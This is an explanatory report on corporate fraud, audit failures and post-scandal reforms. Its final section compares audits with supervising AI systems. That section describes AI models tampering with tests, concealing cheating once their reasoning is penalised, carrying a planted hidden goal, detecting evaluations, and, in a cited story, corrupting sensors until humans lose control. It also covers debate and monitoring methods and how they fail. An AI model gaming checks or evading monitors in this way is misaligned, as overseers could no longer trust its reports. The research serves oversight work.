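- **Unproven fraud.** The companies settled the lawsuits, so no court decided whether managers had meant to deceive. Some restatements may correct honest mistakes.
- **Andersen's clients.** If they had cheated more than other companies, the method would overstate hidden fraud. The researchers found no sign of this in M-scores, F-scores or earlier frauds, and leaving out Texas barely changed the results.
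- **Frauds still hidden.** If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, ordinary scrutiny finds even less than a third.

Extra scrutiny might also have sped up discoveries that would have happened anyway. If so, fewer frauds should have come to light afterwards at Andersen's former clients than at other companies. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups from 2004 to 2006, which suggests that many of the frauds would otherwise have stayed hidden. But with about 50 lawsuits, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

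Other methods give very different answers. A 2018 model cited in the paper implies that 73 per cent of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6 per cent of manipulation is detected. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) estimates that about 14 per cent of the frauds in a sample of 550 firms, or five or six firms, had escaped detection. That model assumes that recorded frauds are a random sample of all frauds, which is false if skilled fraudsters escape more often than clumsy ones, as seems likely. The one-third estimate has a better foundation than either, but it is best treated as a rough guide to large American companies around 2000.

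### The frauds nobody can study

The strongest fact in oversight's defence is that all five frauds ended, but a fraud that never came out could not have been among the cases. Figures on how long frauds last have the same flaw. In *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025), a study of violations by Chinese listed companies, half of the violations on the main market stayed hidden for at least two years, and the longest for 16. Only 2.2 per cent of the frauds were still undetected after eight years, so the paper assumes that a company with no recorded fraud for eight years is honest. But the 2.2 per cent covers only frauds that regulators eventually announced, and a company that was never caught would look the same in the data as an honest one.

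Selection bias also hides the overseers' successes. When a director quietly blocks a bad deal or an auditor makes a client correct its books, there is usually no scandal to study. KPMG AZSA's success at Olympus in 1999 is known mainly because the company was hiding a much larger loss than the one the auditor caught. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge both gaps in their data, so they draw no conclusion about how well boards prevent fraud.

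The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that all large frauds eventually come to light. It does not show that oversight usually fails, because nobody knows how many frauds oversight has prevented.

### When to expect correction

Exposure is most likely when a company owes cash on a date its managers cannot move. Parmalat could forge a bank letter, but it needed real cash to repay bondholders. A company that can pay its bills from real profits, as Olympus could, can meet such deadlines without exposing the fraud.

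Outsiders also need the freedom to investigate, publish and bet against the shares, and an incentive to do so. Germany's measures against Wirecard's critics made scrutiny riskier when it was most useful. Small companies attract less attention. In the Andersen comparison, ordinary scrutiny led to lawsuits over an estimated 29 per cent of frauds at smaller companies, compared with 47 per cent at large ones.

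Even when a fraud comes out, the victims may not get their money back. In ACFE's survey, 56 per cent of organisations recovered nothing and 15 per cent recovered everything. Settlements and fines over Enron came to $7.4bn, about a tenth of the market value that disappeared, though some of that value had never been real. Victims are most likely to recover money when the company still has a sound business or someone liable can pay. Olympus survived, and judges ordered former board members to compensate it, while Wirecard's former managers probably cannot pay what they owe.

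*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* estimates that fraud costs shareholders 1.6 per cent of the value of American listed companies each year, or $830bn in 2021. The figure relies partly on the poor share returns of companies with high M-scores, many of which are honest. It excludes losses to lenders, suppliers, and employees who lose their jobs or pensions.

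## Did the reforms that followed make such frauds harder?

After most of the scandals, lawmakers or standard-setters changed the rules so that overseers would catch the next fraud sooner. Most changes addressed a fault that a particular collapse had exposed.

| Reform | Main requirement | Fault it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, US, 2002 | Chief executives and finance chiefs certify the accounts | Enron's leaders said they had left the accounts to others |
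| Same act | Managers report on internal controls, and at larger companies the auditor does too | Enron's controls on LJM existed mainly on paper |
| Same act | Auditors may not sell clients most consulting services | Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it |
| Same act | The PCAOB inspects audit firms | The profession had policed itself |
| Consolidation rule, US, 2003 | A company includes any entity whose risks it mostly bears | The 3 per cent test ignored who bore the losses |
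| Fraud audit standard, Japan, 2013 | An outgoing auditor passes on fraud concerns to its successor | Olympus's two audit firms disagreed about what one had told the other |
| Financial market integrity law, Germany, 2021 | BaFin alone examines companies' accounts | BaFin and FREP each left Wirecard to the other |

### Certification and control reports

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an executive who wilfully certifies false accounts can face up to 20 years in prison. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under this rule. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the company's fraud, but an Alabama jury acquitted him in 2005. Still, the rule may have helped expose the fraud. One of the five, Weston Smith, was reportedly reluctant to sign the new certification in 2002 and went to prosecutors the following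 year.

Section 404, the most expensive part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, requires managers to assess each year whether the company's controls over its accounts work. Small listed companies do not need a separate opinion on these controls from their auditor. An auditor testing Enron's controls would have looked at the LJM approval forms and could have found that nobody was judging whether the deals were fair. But these tests work less well when a chief executive or finance chief can override the controls.

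### Who bears the losses?

The 2003 consolidation rule applies to entities with little equity of their own. In the earlier example, an entity buys a $100m building with $3m from an outside investor and a bank loan that a company guarantees. The building has a one in ten chance of losing $20m and will otherwise keep its value.

| | Average loss | Borne by the outside investor | Borne by the company |
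|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider covers the first $3m | $2.0m | $0.3m (15%) | $1.7m (85%) |
| Outsider covers the first $12m | $2.0m | $1.2m (60%) | $0.8m (40%) |

Under the old rule, the company could leave the entity out of its accounts in both cases. Under the 2003 rule, the company must consolidate the entity in the first row, because it bears most of the average loss. It can avoid consolidation by paying an outsider to cover a little more of the loss, as in the second row. The company would then keep the debt off its books, even though it would bear $38m of a $50m loss, because its estimate did not include that outcome.

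Banks sold notes of this kind to outside investors before the 2008 financial crisis. In December 2007 Citigroup brought onto its balance sheet $49bn of assets from investment vehicles it had previously kept off it. American rule-makers changed the test again in 2009, so that it depends mainly on who controls the entity's most important activities and could bear significant losses or receive significant gains.

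A better rule would probably not have stopped Chewco, which broke the old one because of a side agreement that Andersen said it never saw. A better rule would have mattered more for the Raptors, which met the old requirement of 3 per cent outside equity on paper while Enron bore almost all the risk.

### What the studies found

The law professor John Coates and the accounting researcher Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on Sarbanes-Oxley in 2014. They concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but found only weak evidence that the act was the cause. The act covered every large listed company at about the same time, just after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom had frightened managers and auditors, so researchers had no unaffected group for comparison.

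The number of restatements is not clear evidence of whether the reforms worked. The research firm Audit Analytics counted about 1,800 in 2006 and fewer than 500 in 2019. The early peak partly reflects auditors finding old mistakes when they first tested companies' controls. The later fall may mean accounts became more accurate, but there were also fewer listed companies, and auditors may have found fewer mistakes because they checked less carefully.

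Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that after 2002 managers relied less on accruals to adjust profits and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These decisions are legal and leave the accounts accurate, but they can harm the company.

In 2004 American companies had to follow Section 404 if investors other than insiders held at least $75m of their shares, while smaller ones got a delay. Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and just below that line. Those above it reported their profits more cautiously, but their audit fees nearly doubled and their market value fell relative to the others. For investors in these small companies, the costs exceeded the benefits.

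In an SEC survey published in 2009, companies whose auditors also reported on their controls spent an average of $2.3m a year complying with Section 404, down from $2.9m before regulators simplified the rules in 2007.

Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) studied small companies that do not need an auditor's opinion on their controls. They estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388m in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. They also estimated that some companies' failure to disclose and fix poor controls cost $719m in future earnings. The earnings estimate is much less certain than the fee savings because it depends on a statistical model of which companies were hiding weaknesses.

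The control reports also give less warning than lawmakers hoped. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that later restated their accounts because of weak controls. Only about a third had reported those weaknesses while the accounts were wrong. The rest had told investors that their controls worked.

### The company still pays the auditor

Critics argue that these rules added paperwork and fees without removing the main conflict of interest, because a company still chooses and pays its auditor. The law professor Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that Congress had rushed through old proposals, such as the limits on consulting, that had little evidence behind them. In 2011 the PCAOB considered requiring companies to change audit firms at regular intervals, but dropped the idea after opposition from companies and Congress.

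Some alternatives would change who pays the auditor. The accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed that companies buy insurance against false accounts, with the insurer hiring the auditor and bearing the loss if the audit fails. The auditor would then work for a client that wants to find fraud. No country has adopted the system, so nobody knows what the insurance would cost or whether insurers would cover the riskiest companies.

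The strongest reply to the critics is that Sarbanes-Oxley changed who checks the auditor. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, and an audit firm cannot choose a more lenient inspector. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries that would not let the PCAOB inspect audit firms. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to report weak controls and to warn that a client might not survive. This suggests that auditors challenge clients more when an inspector may check their work, even if the client still pays them. The Gujarat pollution experiment also found that outside checks helped, but it changed how auditors were paid at the same time.

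### What Japan's law missed, and what Germany changed

Japan had a version of Section 404 before the Olympus scandal broke. It applied to financial years starting in or after April 2008, so Olympus reported on its controls in the year it wrote off most of the value of the three small companies, and again in the year it paid Axam $620m. The official guidance told companies to concentrate on sales, money owed by customers and inventory, in business units that made up about two-thirds of revenue. Olympus's false assets were in acquisitions, and the people hiding them included the president and a corporate auditor.

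Toshiba, the Japanese electronics group, had outside directors and an audit committee years before Japanese law pushed other companies toward them. In 2015 investigators found that it had overstated its profits by about ¥152bn over seven years. A former Toshiba finance chief chaired the audit committee. The company's auditor, Ernst & Young ShinNihon, had also given Olympus clean opinions.

Germany's 2021 law addressed the faults at Wirecard more directly. It ended FREP's role from January 2022 and gave BaFin the power to demand documents from third parties and search premises. Listed companies must now change audit firms after ten years, and the law removed the cap on auditors' liability to listed clients for gross negligence. BaFin also barred its staff from trading shares in the companies it supervises.

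An early test of the reforms came in October 2021, when the short seller Viceroy Research attacked the German property group Adler. In August 2022, BaFin announced that an Adler subsidiary had overvalued a building project in Düsseldorf by at least €170m in its 2019 accounts. BaFin responded better than it had in the Wirecard case, when it pursued the company's critics, but valuing a building site is easier than finding out whether payment partners in Asia exist. By law, the audited company still pays its auditor.

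### Britain's reform after Carillion

Carillion, a British construction and services company, collapsed in January 2018 with about £7bn of liabilities and £29m in cash. The government promised to reform auditing and replace the Financial Reporting Council with a stronger regulator. By late 2026 Parliament had not passed the main law for these reforms.

Ministers shelved Britain's audit reform bill in 2023, Labour revived it in 2024 and the government scrapped it in January 2026, according to City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to 'avoid' costs on firms*. The bill would have treated some large private companies as "public interest entities", whose audits receive closer scrutiny (Grogan-Fenn, *Regulation Regression*, 2026). Lobbying had already weakened it. Ministers had cut back plans to oversee large private companies' audits more strictly, share audits between the four biggest firms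 and smaller ones, and make directors more liable, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Britse regering schrapt langverwachte hervorming accountancy* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

In *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation* (2026), Blair McDougall, the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee that the reforms would be beneficial but that some would raise companies' costs. He also argued that audits had improved considerably since 2018 and that parliamentary time was short. He still intended to give the FRC full legal status but gave no date. Investor and business groups replied that cancelling the reform made further collapses without adequate warning more likely, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026).

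In September the UK government began consulting on exempting more medium-sized companies from audits, but the proposal had not become law (Salvador, 2026, *UK considers wider audit exemptions in company reporting overhaul*).

Some changes did not need Parliament. The FRC now registers the firms that audit public interest entities, and the four biggest firms agreed to run their audit businesses separately from their consulting. For financial years starting in 2026, Britain's corporate governance code asks boards to declare whether their main controls work. Unlike Section 404, the code does not require an auditor's opinion on the declaration, and a company may omit the declaration if it explains why.

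### What Britain's regulator still finds

The FRC's *Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026) reports that the regulator opened seven investigations and resolved eleven in the year to March 2026, with £18.2m in fines before discounts, up from £14.5m a year earlier. The recurring failings in its concluded audit cases included too little scepticism, too little evidence and poor handling of fraud risk. Auditors at the five companies had the same failings.

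The FRC also closed eleven milder cases by agreeing improvements with the audit firms. In seven of them, the FRC said, auditors had tested journal entries badly. Journal entries are the individual records that make up the accounts, and a manager who wants to add a false sale usually has to create one.

Audit firms can have trouble supervising their own staff too. Between 2012 and 2019, a senior manager at BDO, one of Britain's largest audit firms, put partners' signatures on 39 audit reports without the partners' knowledge. The manager also created false audit evidence. The FRC later sanctioned BDO and two partners for failures of supervision.

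Punishment is often slow. The FRC opened its case against Carillion's accountants in March 2018 and settled with the last of them in December 2025.

In July 2026 the FRC fined EY £1.2m over its 2021 audit of Made.com, an online furniture shop that went into administration in November 2022. The FRC's *Sanctions against Ernst & Young LLP and Ms Julie Carlyle* (2026) reports that EY admitted relying on managers' forecasts without challenging their assumptions enough. The team also did not check the formulas in the company's forecasting models, according to Accountancy Age's *Beyond the fine*. The FRC did not claim that Made.com's accounts were false, so this was not a missed fraud. But an auditor who accepts a forecast without checking its formulas would also have accepted many of Enron's valuations. The FRC penalised EY for weak evidence, which is probably a better deterrent than punishing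 only auditors whose clients turn out to be dishonest.

### The American regulator

The PCAOB has survived but is getting smaller. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have merged it into the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman and three new board members to the PCAOB, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1m, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). SEC chairman Paul Atkins described the fee that funds the board as a tax on companies and brokers.

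The PCAOB has approved a budget of $350m for 2027, which the SEC must also approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). It planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has delayed a new standard on how audit firms check the quality of their own work, and its chairman wants comments on which parts are unnecessary (Mondaq, 2026, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*).

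The SEC is setting up its own group to investigate auditors, and National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that it may replace the PCAOB as the main enforcer. One argument for the change is that Sarbanes-Oxley makes the PCAOB keep its cases secret until they end, which the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said leads audit firms to drag them out. But the SEC brought only 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in its 2026 financial year, down from 456, according to Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The agency calls this a retooling. The PCAOB is also continuing its enforcement work, and in November it created five specialist enforcement units, according to Bramwell's *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (2026).

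### First Brands and Tricolor

Two American companies that went bankrupt in September 2025 show how far the reforms reached. First Brands, a car parts maker, had more than $9bn of liabilities and $12m in its bank accounts, according to CBS News' *First Brands founder Patrick James and brother Edward indicted on fraud charges*. Tricolor, a Texas car dealer that lent to buyers with poor credit, owed lenders about $923m, according to the law firm Cadwalader.

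First Brands borrowed against its customers' unpaid bills and its inventory, partly through special-purpose entities. Prosecutors allege that founder Patrick James and his brother Edward used fake or inflated invoices and pledged the same assets two or three times, according to the Justice Department's *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* and National Law Review's *First Brands After Conversion*. Both have pleaded not guilty. A former finance vice-president has pleaded guilty, according to The Brake Report.

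Prosecutors allege that Tricolor's chief executive, Daniel Chu, directed a similar scheme that began in 2018 and included falsified loan data. The former finance chief and another finance executive have pleaded guilty and are cooperating, according to the Justice Department and American Banker's *Tricolor indictment alleges nearly $1B defrauded from banks*. Bloomberg Government's *Tricolor Founder, Ex-COO Plead Not Guilty to Fraud Charges* (2026) reports that Chu and the former chief operating officer deny the charges.

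Both companies were private, so the main Sarbanes-Oxley rules did not apply to them. They did not have to publish certified accounts or report on their internal controls, and the PCAOB does not inspect audits of private companies. Fraud law did apply, but prosecutors used it only after the money was gone.

Some of the lenders were listed banks with strict controls, but those controls are meant to keep the banks' own accounts accurate. JPMorgan Chase wrote off $170m on Tricolor in a quarter when it earned about $14bn. Such a loss barely affects the bank's accounts, so the bank's auditor has little reason to check the borrower's loans one by one.

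The alleged double pledging is also hard for any single lender to catch. A company with one genuine unpaid invoice for $10m could borrow $9m against it from each of three lenders. Each lender could call the customer, who would truthfully confirm owing $10m. The company would then have $27m of debt backed by $10m, and none of the lenders would have found a problem. Direct confirmation, which would have exposed Parmalat, exposes this fraud only if someone compares the three lenders' records.

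According to National Law Review, several of First Brands' financing programmes relied on the same reports, which the company had prepared itself and which nobody could later match to actual invoices or stock. The publication advises lenders to get direct access to a borrower's bank and accounting records, confirm debts with customers, and give each asset a number that every lender can check. Lenders can write these terms into their contracts without a new law, but a borrower can refuse them as long as another lender will accept its word.

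## What do these cases imply for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check?

AI systems now write software and carry out research, and the people in charge of them cannot always tell whether the work is sound. Some researchers compare the AI system to a manager whom a business owner does not understand. Others compare the company that builds the system to one that publishes accounts, and ask how outside auditors could check the company.

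### The child and the chief executive

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no trusted adviser, CVs or references, and must choose on the basis of an interview or a work trial. The applicants include "Saints", who want to look after the child, "Sycophants", who do whatever pleases the child now, and "Schemers", who say whatever will get them the job and then follow their own plans. All three types could pass a test designed by an eight-year-old.

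The child stands for the people who train an AI model. They give the model a task, score its answer and automatically adjust the model so that it would have scored higher, then repeat this millions or billions of times. They see the scores but usually know little about how the model earns them. Cotra's example of a sycophant is a model that gives financial advice and scores well when customers seem to make money. It may learn to put their money into Ponzi schemes. Developers could mark such advice down once they discovered it, but she thought models might then "just learn to cover their tracks better".

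Cotra called the analogy imperfect and reported that more optimistic researchers find it too anthropomorphic, because a model may have no long-term goals. The fraud cases suggest another weakness, since an eight-year-old fails through ignorance, whereas Enron's directors knew enough to object but did not. People who supervise AI systems may likewise fail well before the work becomes too hard for them to follow.

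### Success on every measure

In 2021, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote a story about a society that judges AI systems by results because it no longer understands their work. One early failure resembles the Wirecard fraud: "My factory colluded with the auditors who were valuing its output." The quarterly report looked excellent, but there was no revenue behind it. People respond sensibly by penalising the systems whenever a fraud comes to light, installing more sensors, and "audit[ing] the auditors". This stops every failure that somebody would later notice. Eventually the systems corrupt the sensors, and the reports stay perfect while people lose control.

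Christiano's story assumes that getting AI systems to do what people intend is harder than he expected, and that society copes more competently than he expected. He did not offer it as his central forecast.

Part of the mechanism in Christiano's story already operates in accounting, where the frauds that survive a check are the ones that can pass it. Forged payments like Satyam's, for example, can give a company a better M-score than an honest company would get. But companies also deal with outsiders, such as bondholders who expect repayment on a set date. In Christiano's story these outsiders are gone because AI systems run nearly everything. His ending is therefore much less likely while people keep some sources of information that the supervised systems cannot influence.

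### Company audits as a model

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audits in fields ranging from nursing homes to children's toys. They worried that proposals for regulating AI relied on audits that the developer commissions, pays for and controls. They thought such an audit might be no different from a company checking itself if the developer also decides what the auditor may see and no action has to follow from the findings.

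Two makers of software for screening job applicants influenced their own audits. Pymetrics helped its auditors frame the questions, in what the auditors called a "cooperative audit". HireVue set the scope of its audit and required people to sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the results. Evidence from other industries suggests that such arrangements can affect what auditors find. Car owners who can choose their emissions tester tend to choose a lenient one, and an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before.

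Independence alone is not enough either, because an auditor with the access and skill to find a problem may not look for it. According to Raji and colleagues, the US government's standards institute tested face-recognition software regularly for years without measuring how error rates differed between groups of people. When it did, it found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

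*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the comparison to the developers of the most capable models. A developer usually publishes a "system card" with a new model, describing the tests it ran and the risks it found. The paper treats this card as the equivalent of a company's accounts, and the developer's safety and security measures as its internal controls. It proposes that outside auditors examine both, using confidential information, and state how much assurance each audit provides on a four-level scale.

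On the scale for AI audits from Brundage and colleagues, Level 1 is the best current practice. At Level 4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer, which nobody yet knows how to do. The scale addresses an old complaint about company audits, that readers often think a clean opinion rules out fraud. Brundage and colleagues add that audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, so an AI audit should either state that it does not cover some kinds of deception or get unusually deep access.

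Enron was a small client for Andersen as a whole, although the partners in Houston depended on it. The paper presents the case as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. That warning fits AI evaluators better than it fits Andersen, since only a few companies build the most capable models, and an evaluator who falls out with one of them has few others to turn to. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the practice at first hand but would also gain work if audits became compulsory.

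### Where the comparison holds

An AI developer writes the system card for its own model, as managers write a company's accounts, and controls most of the evidence behind it. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most outside evaluators could only send questions to a model and read its answers, as any customer can. They rarely if ever received the training data or detailed documentation. Developers took part voluntarily, under confidential contracts, and could influence when an assessment took place and what the evaluator published. An evaluator with an embarrassing result risked losing access to the next model, much as auditors who expose a fraud often lose the client.

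Sometimes the system under review also helps to write the report. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. To its credit, the company disclosed that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Any error could be in either direction, because a developer might want to look advanced or safe. But readers cannot treat the figure as they would an outsider's measurement.

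Even outside evaluators need to catch cheating to measure a model accurately. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it reported that cheating had affected its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and that it did not consider the resulting figures robust. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, completes 50 properly and passes another 20 by tampering with the test. An evaluator who missed the tampering would count 70 successes instead of 50.

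| Treatment of the 20 cheated tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50 of 100, or 50% |
| Leave them out | 50 of 80, or 62.5% |
| Count them as successes | 70 of 100, or 70% |

None of these is obviously right, because a model that cheated might or might not have solved the task properly if the short cut had been closed. All three figures also assume that the evaluator found every case of cheating. Accountants face a similar choice when several estimates of a contract's value are reasonable. METR handled it better than Enron did, because it told readers how much depended on the choice.

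Developers increasingly use AI models to check other models, which raises the problem of checkers who rely on one another, as Enron's did. This can happen even if the models never consult one another, because they may make the same mistakes. If three checkers each miss one fault in ten, all three will miss one fault in a thousand if their errors are independent, but still one in ten if they all miss the same faults.

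Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Also in 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves, and that the mistakes of more capable models were becoming more alike. An audit committee would have a similar problem if it hired a second firm with the same training, methods and sources as the first.

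The amount of work is harder to deal with. Like Enron's audit committee, AI evaluators have little time. Brundage and colleagues report that assessments rarely last more than a few weeks and often only days, and they estimate that a few hundred people worldwide do this work full time. Developers sometimes change the model during the test, and a conclusion that was accurate when it was reached can mislead within weeks. A company's annual accounts don't go out of date in this way because they describe a fixed period.

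Haste also makes reviewers easier to persuade. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human approval and asked people to judge the answers within three to ten minutes. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming. Reviewers had rewarded answers that looked right to them, though nobody had trained the models to mislead. Forgers likewise produce bank confirmations that look right to auditors.

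### Where the comparison breaks down

A supervisor can give an AI system the same task 3,000 times, whereas an auditor cannot ask a finance director to prepare the same accounts that often. If a model misbehaves on average once in 1,000 attempts, a single trial will almost certainly miss it, while 3,000 trials have a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. This is a great advantage over company audits, provided that the model behaves in the tests as it does at work.

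An AI system may be able to tell when it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 records of language models in use, some from tests and some from real work, and asked other models to tell them apart. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked a random test as more test-like than a random real case 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for a group of humans. Newer models may well do better. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily behave differently in it, but it has the opportunity to, like a finance director who knows where the auditor looks.

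Supervisors can also plant faults and count how many a checker finds. Fraud researchers can't do this, so Dyck and colleagues had to rely on Andersen's collapse for even a rough estimate of how many frauds go undetected.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal of pleasing the automated scorer used in its training, including by exploiting the scorer's known flaws. Four teams who did not know the goal then tried to discover it. The three that had the training data and could examine the model's inner workings succeeded. The fourth could only question the model from outside, and failed.

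The fourth team was like an investor reading Enron's footnotes, and it had about as much access as most outside evaluators of real models. The other three had an easier task than finding an unplanned fault, because the training data included documents written to instil the goal, and a search could find them. Results from one planted goal are also weak evidence of how often teams would detect other kinds. Still, the experiment supports the demand for deeper access more directly than any fraud case does, because all four teams examined the same model.

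Supervisors can also run many copies of an AI auditor, because software is easy to copy. Later in 2025 Anthropic had AI agents investigate the same model. A single agent found the hidden goal 13 per cent of the time, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42 per cent. The agents were copies of the same auditor, so extra checkers can help even when they share blind spots.

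Some models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives supervisors something like the minutes of a private meeting. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a weaker model to watch a stronger one that was learning to write software. The stronger model sometimes cheated, for example by ending a program before the tests could run. The weaker model caught about 60 per cent of the cheating when it saw only the stronger model's actions, and 95 per cent when it could also read the reasoning.

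When the researchers then penalised the stronger model for reasoning that mentioned cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A supervisor who punishes what the written reasoning reveals may end up with records as uninformative as those at Wirecard, whose managers kept no minutes of their board meetings. It is safer to read the reasoning but leave it out of the model's score, although the developer then gives up an easy way to make the model look better behaved.

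A debt that falls due can expose a fraud, as Parmalat's unpaid bond did, but flawed AI research may never face a comparable test. A program's crash shows at once that something is wrong, whereas no event may ever contradict a subtly biased safety test or advice about the next twenty years. Supervisors can create some checks by asking for predictions that outside events will soon settle, but they have no equivalent for the rest of the work.

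The financial motives behind corporate fraud also don't apply to an AI model, which has no bonus to earn or shares to sell. Its training score can have a similar effect to a bonus, but a model can't show the warning sign of living beyond its means. The legal distinction between fraud and error is also of little help, because it depends on intent. If a program passed by altering its own test, a reviewer should reject the work whether or not the model can be said to have intended it.

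Enron's directors found it awkward to ask Andrew Fastow what he earned. Supervisors can ask an AI model for its evidence repeatedly without offending it, and it has no personal ties to board members. Much of the deference in the fraud cases was towards people, and this can still hinder the supervision of AI, because an engineer who doubts a model may have to tell a manager who has promised to release it.

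### Can a weaker judge supervise a stronger system?

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Its proponents hope that the honest side can expose the other's errors, so that the judge needs only to follow the argument. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and tested it on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that was given only six pixels, chosen by the debaters.

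In later tests, people or language models acted as judges and answered questions about stories they could not read. The debaters could read the stories and quote from them.

| Experiment | Judge | Comparison | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Simple program | Six pixels chosen at random | 59% | 89% |
| Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | One adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer | 74% | 84% |
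| Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Weaker language model | No help | 48% | 76% |
| Same study | People | No help | 60% | 88% |

In the Khan study each question had two possible answers, and without help the weaker model did no better than chance. The baseline in the Michael study is closer to the situation of a company's audit committee, which usually hears one account of a deal, from the manager who wants it approved. Adding a second expert with a reason to disagree raised accuracy by ten percentage points.

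Much of this success depended on the quotations. In the later experiments, a judge could rely on a quoted passage being in the story, even though the argument built on it might be misleading. Satyam's auditors had no such assurance that their bank letters were genuine. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate worked better than a single adviser on every type of task when the adviser was equally likely to argue for the right or wrong answer. Debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On tasks such as mathematics, where the judge already had the whole question, the results of that comparison were mixed.

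Beth Barnes and Christiano had described a deeper difficulty in 2020. A dishonest debater can build an argument from many plausible steps, one of which must be wrong, without either side being able to say which. The honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere. Sherron Watkins was in nearly this position at Enron before she narrowed her complaint to who would bear the Raptors' losses. Her question worked because somebody had to bear them. There may be no similar shortcut for arguments that don't involve a fixed total, like those losses, that has to be accounted for.

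Another method is to give the human reviewer an AI critic. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) found that people noticed about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic to review code, partly on subtle bugs that people had inserted and described. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's criticism to a paid human's 63 per cent of the time, and the model caught more bugs.

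The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. As with the M-score, most warnings may be wrong if real faults are rare, and a reviewer who has dismissed forty false warnings may well dismiss the next one even if it is real.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues studied how quickly supervision weakens as the gap in ability between an overseer and a stronger system grows. They treated supervision as a contest between the two and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9 per cent of the available game points. The contests were a debate, the party game Mafia (in which some players hide their role), a search for a flaw hidden in code, and a war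 game.

One approach is a chain of supervision in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which, if it passes, checks the next. When the strongest model was 400 points above the trusted one, the chain succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in a debate, 13.5 per cent in the game Mafia, 10.0 per cent in a test involving a hidden flaw and 9.4 per cent in a war game. The rates fell further as the supervised systems became stronger.

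A chain of supervision needs the right number of links, and one break anywhere ruins it. If checking is easier than doing, the overseer might start with a 400-point advantage, which would equal a total gap of 400 points. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the study.

| Links in the chain | Gap at each link | Chance that each link holds | Chance that the whole chain holds |
|---|---|---|---|
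| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 50 | 88% | 37% |

Shorter gaps make each check easier, but each added link can fail. The table also assumes that the links fail independently, but the approvals at Enron did not.

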